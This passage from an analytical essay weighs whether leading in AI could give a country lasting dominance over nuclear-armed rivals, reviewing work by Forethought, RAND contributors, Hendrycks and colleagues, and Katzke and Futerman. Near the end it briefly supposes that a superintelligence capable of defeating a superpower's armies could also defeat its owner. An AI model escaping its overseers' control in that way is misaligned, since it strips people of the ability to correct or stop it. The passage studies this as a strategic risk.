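Armed forces are slow to absorb new technology even when they own it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that can't assimilate AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet by early 2026 this capacity had not changed the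 foundations of national power. They could not tell whether the models were too weak or people had not yet learned to use them.

Some delays would remain even if the technology arrived overnight. Winter-Levy expects governments to need time to test it, develop new doctrine and coordinate, especially for an operation with thousands of steps and no full rehearsal. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's locations for every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to stake the country on them.

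Whether a lead would give power over a nuclear-armed rival depends on how fast the leader can turn AI into military advantage compared with how fast the rival can adapt. If the leader is quicker, there is a dangerous period before the rival adapts. Winter-Levy thinks such periods would be hardest to notice when a country uses AI to improve its analysis of data it already collects, because the rival's satellites would have nothing new to photograph. By contrast, a shield of 100,000 interceptors would be visible for years before it worked.

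### New weapons

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Pimpale also lists biological weapons and nanotechnology as possible routes. He expects an AI leader to develop weapons that people already foresee before entirely unknown ones, which gives rivals some idea of what to prepare for.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Drones could win a conventional war, as American technology did against Iraq in the Gulf, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AI is more likely to threaten security by helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which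 wouldn't give the leading country power over anyone.

New weapons also take time, which AI can shorten but not eliminate. Suppose a program needs six years of design and four of experiments, construction and training. If AI made the design work instant and left the rest unchanged, the weapon would still take four years. Robots could shorten those four years, but someone would have to build the robots first.

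### Outgrowing everyone else

A country whose economy far outgrew its rivals' might not need to defeat them. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether such growth could produce a decisive advantage without aggression. The author calls the conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

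When economies all grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AI and robots could change this by letting a country turn its output directly into more workers, which produce more output. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. This is the same kind of accelerating curve as in the argument for a growing AI lead, but here the larger economy also climbs faster. The table applies the formula to a bloc with 60% of world output and a second bloc with the other 40%. They start at growth rates of 5% and 3.3% a year, and neither trades with the other or copies its technology.

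| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

More than half of the change in shares comes in the last five years, when the larger bloc's growth rate rises from 20% a year to 1,000%. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

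The bloc must start with more than half of world output, or the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it instead. The United States has about a quarter, though Forethought thinks AI might raise its share to around 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. Together, the United States and its allies already have more than half. They would have to accept a temporary loss of income from cutting off trade, since no country makes everything it needs.

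The essay treats diffusion as the most serious objection. American AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell advice to a German factory, for example, and the robots built with that advice would be in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large, coordinated effort by a government willing to make its own companies poorer. In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader cited Kokotajlo's old argument that spying and copying happen at a human pace, so they couldn't keep up with an economy advancing 100 times as fast as normal. This is a good reply if growth is that fast, but copying could also speed up if the follower has capable AI of its own.

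Wealth alone has not brought control over nuclear powers. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at 1,000 to one, and neither can make North Korea give up what it cares about most. But a large enough economy could eventually pay for military ways to overcome a nuclear deterrent. A country with 100 times its rival's output could spend ten dollars to offset each dollar its rival spends and still devote a smaller share of its income to the contest. Outgrowing the rest of the world would therefore threaten deterrence indirectly, and the rival would have years of warning.

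### What the rival does in the meantime

If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world, as a commentary published by LawAI points out. If AI does threaten deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it. They might build more nuclear weapons, prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, or let lower-ranking officers launch them. These steps make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but they also make an accidental war more likely.

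They may also respond to a threat that doesn't exist. According to a RAND report on systems for tracking nuclear launchers, quoted in Government Executive (2018), such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes the same point about advanced AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, but a government that believes one is possible could still attack to prevent it.

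Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger as a deterrent. In their proposal, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centers. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying for a monopoly.

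The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company can automate its research without outsiders noticing, so a rival may not know when to act. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large, the leader has already trained its best systems. A government would therefore have to attack while it was least sure of the threat. Mueller adds that covert sabotage may be hard to trace, which makes a threat of punishment less convincing. The leader could also protect its data centers, or try to reassure its rival by sharing technology and allowing inspections.

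In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps sees the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI as the main danger, and suggests that a faster, more open race might reduce miscalculation. Brundage expects racing to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a country trying to gain a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to hide its progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

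### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this belief makes racing dangerous. If American leaders believe it, Chinese and Russian leaders can believe it too, and would then see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might prefer a limited attack on data centers or chip factories to certain defeat later, even at some risk of nuclear war.

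The paper gives only three ways around this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. It describes secrecy as unlikely for a project of this size. If the rivals think they can win, then the race is close and the United States has no assured victory to justify the risk.

They conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will also hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The solution would be an agreement whose terms each side could check. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue almost the opposite, that military and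 civilian AI are so alike that checking an ordinary arms treaty would expose a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description fits the present industry better, because companies train and sell their most capable models for civilian use.

*The Manhattan Trap* is a strong reply to the extreme view. It is a weaker reply to those who expect AI to bring a useful but limited advantage, as Anthropic does in its paper on China. A limited advantage gives rivals less reason to risk war, but it also gives the leader less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

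### What permanence would take

A leader that had disarmed its rivals would still have to stop them from recovering. It would need to find and close every serious AI project, restrict advanced chips, and prevent new nuclear weapons for as long as it wanted to keep its advantage. It could not rely on its own progress alone, because rivals could catch up once that progress slowed. Forethought suggests that a country could make an economic lead more durable by claiming most of the solar system's resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so this could leave other countries with very little room to grow. Forethought considers it a key uncertainty whether a modest lead on Earth would let one country claim nearly all of those resources.

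The leader would also have to keep control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would also leave people the least time to notice and correct a dangerous system. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too, in which case the advantage might be permanent but no country would hold it.

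Finally, the government would have to last. Whoever controlled an AI that could dominate foreign armies could also use it against courts, voters and political opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman expect this to end liberal democracy in the country that wins. If elections survived, a later government might give up the advantage by sharing the technology or ending the controls. A coalition would also have to stay together. Forethought suggests that a common ideology, or commitments enforced by AI, might stop its members from turning on one another.

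Even a small yearly risk of losing the lead adds up over a long period. If the leader has a 1% chance each year of losing its position, through a coup, an election, a leak or a failure of its AI, the probability that it still has the position after 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%. Bostrom's singleton might achieve that with surveillance that detects every threat, but a democracy that built such a system would give up much of what it had raced to protect.
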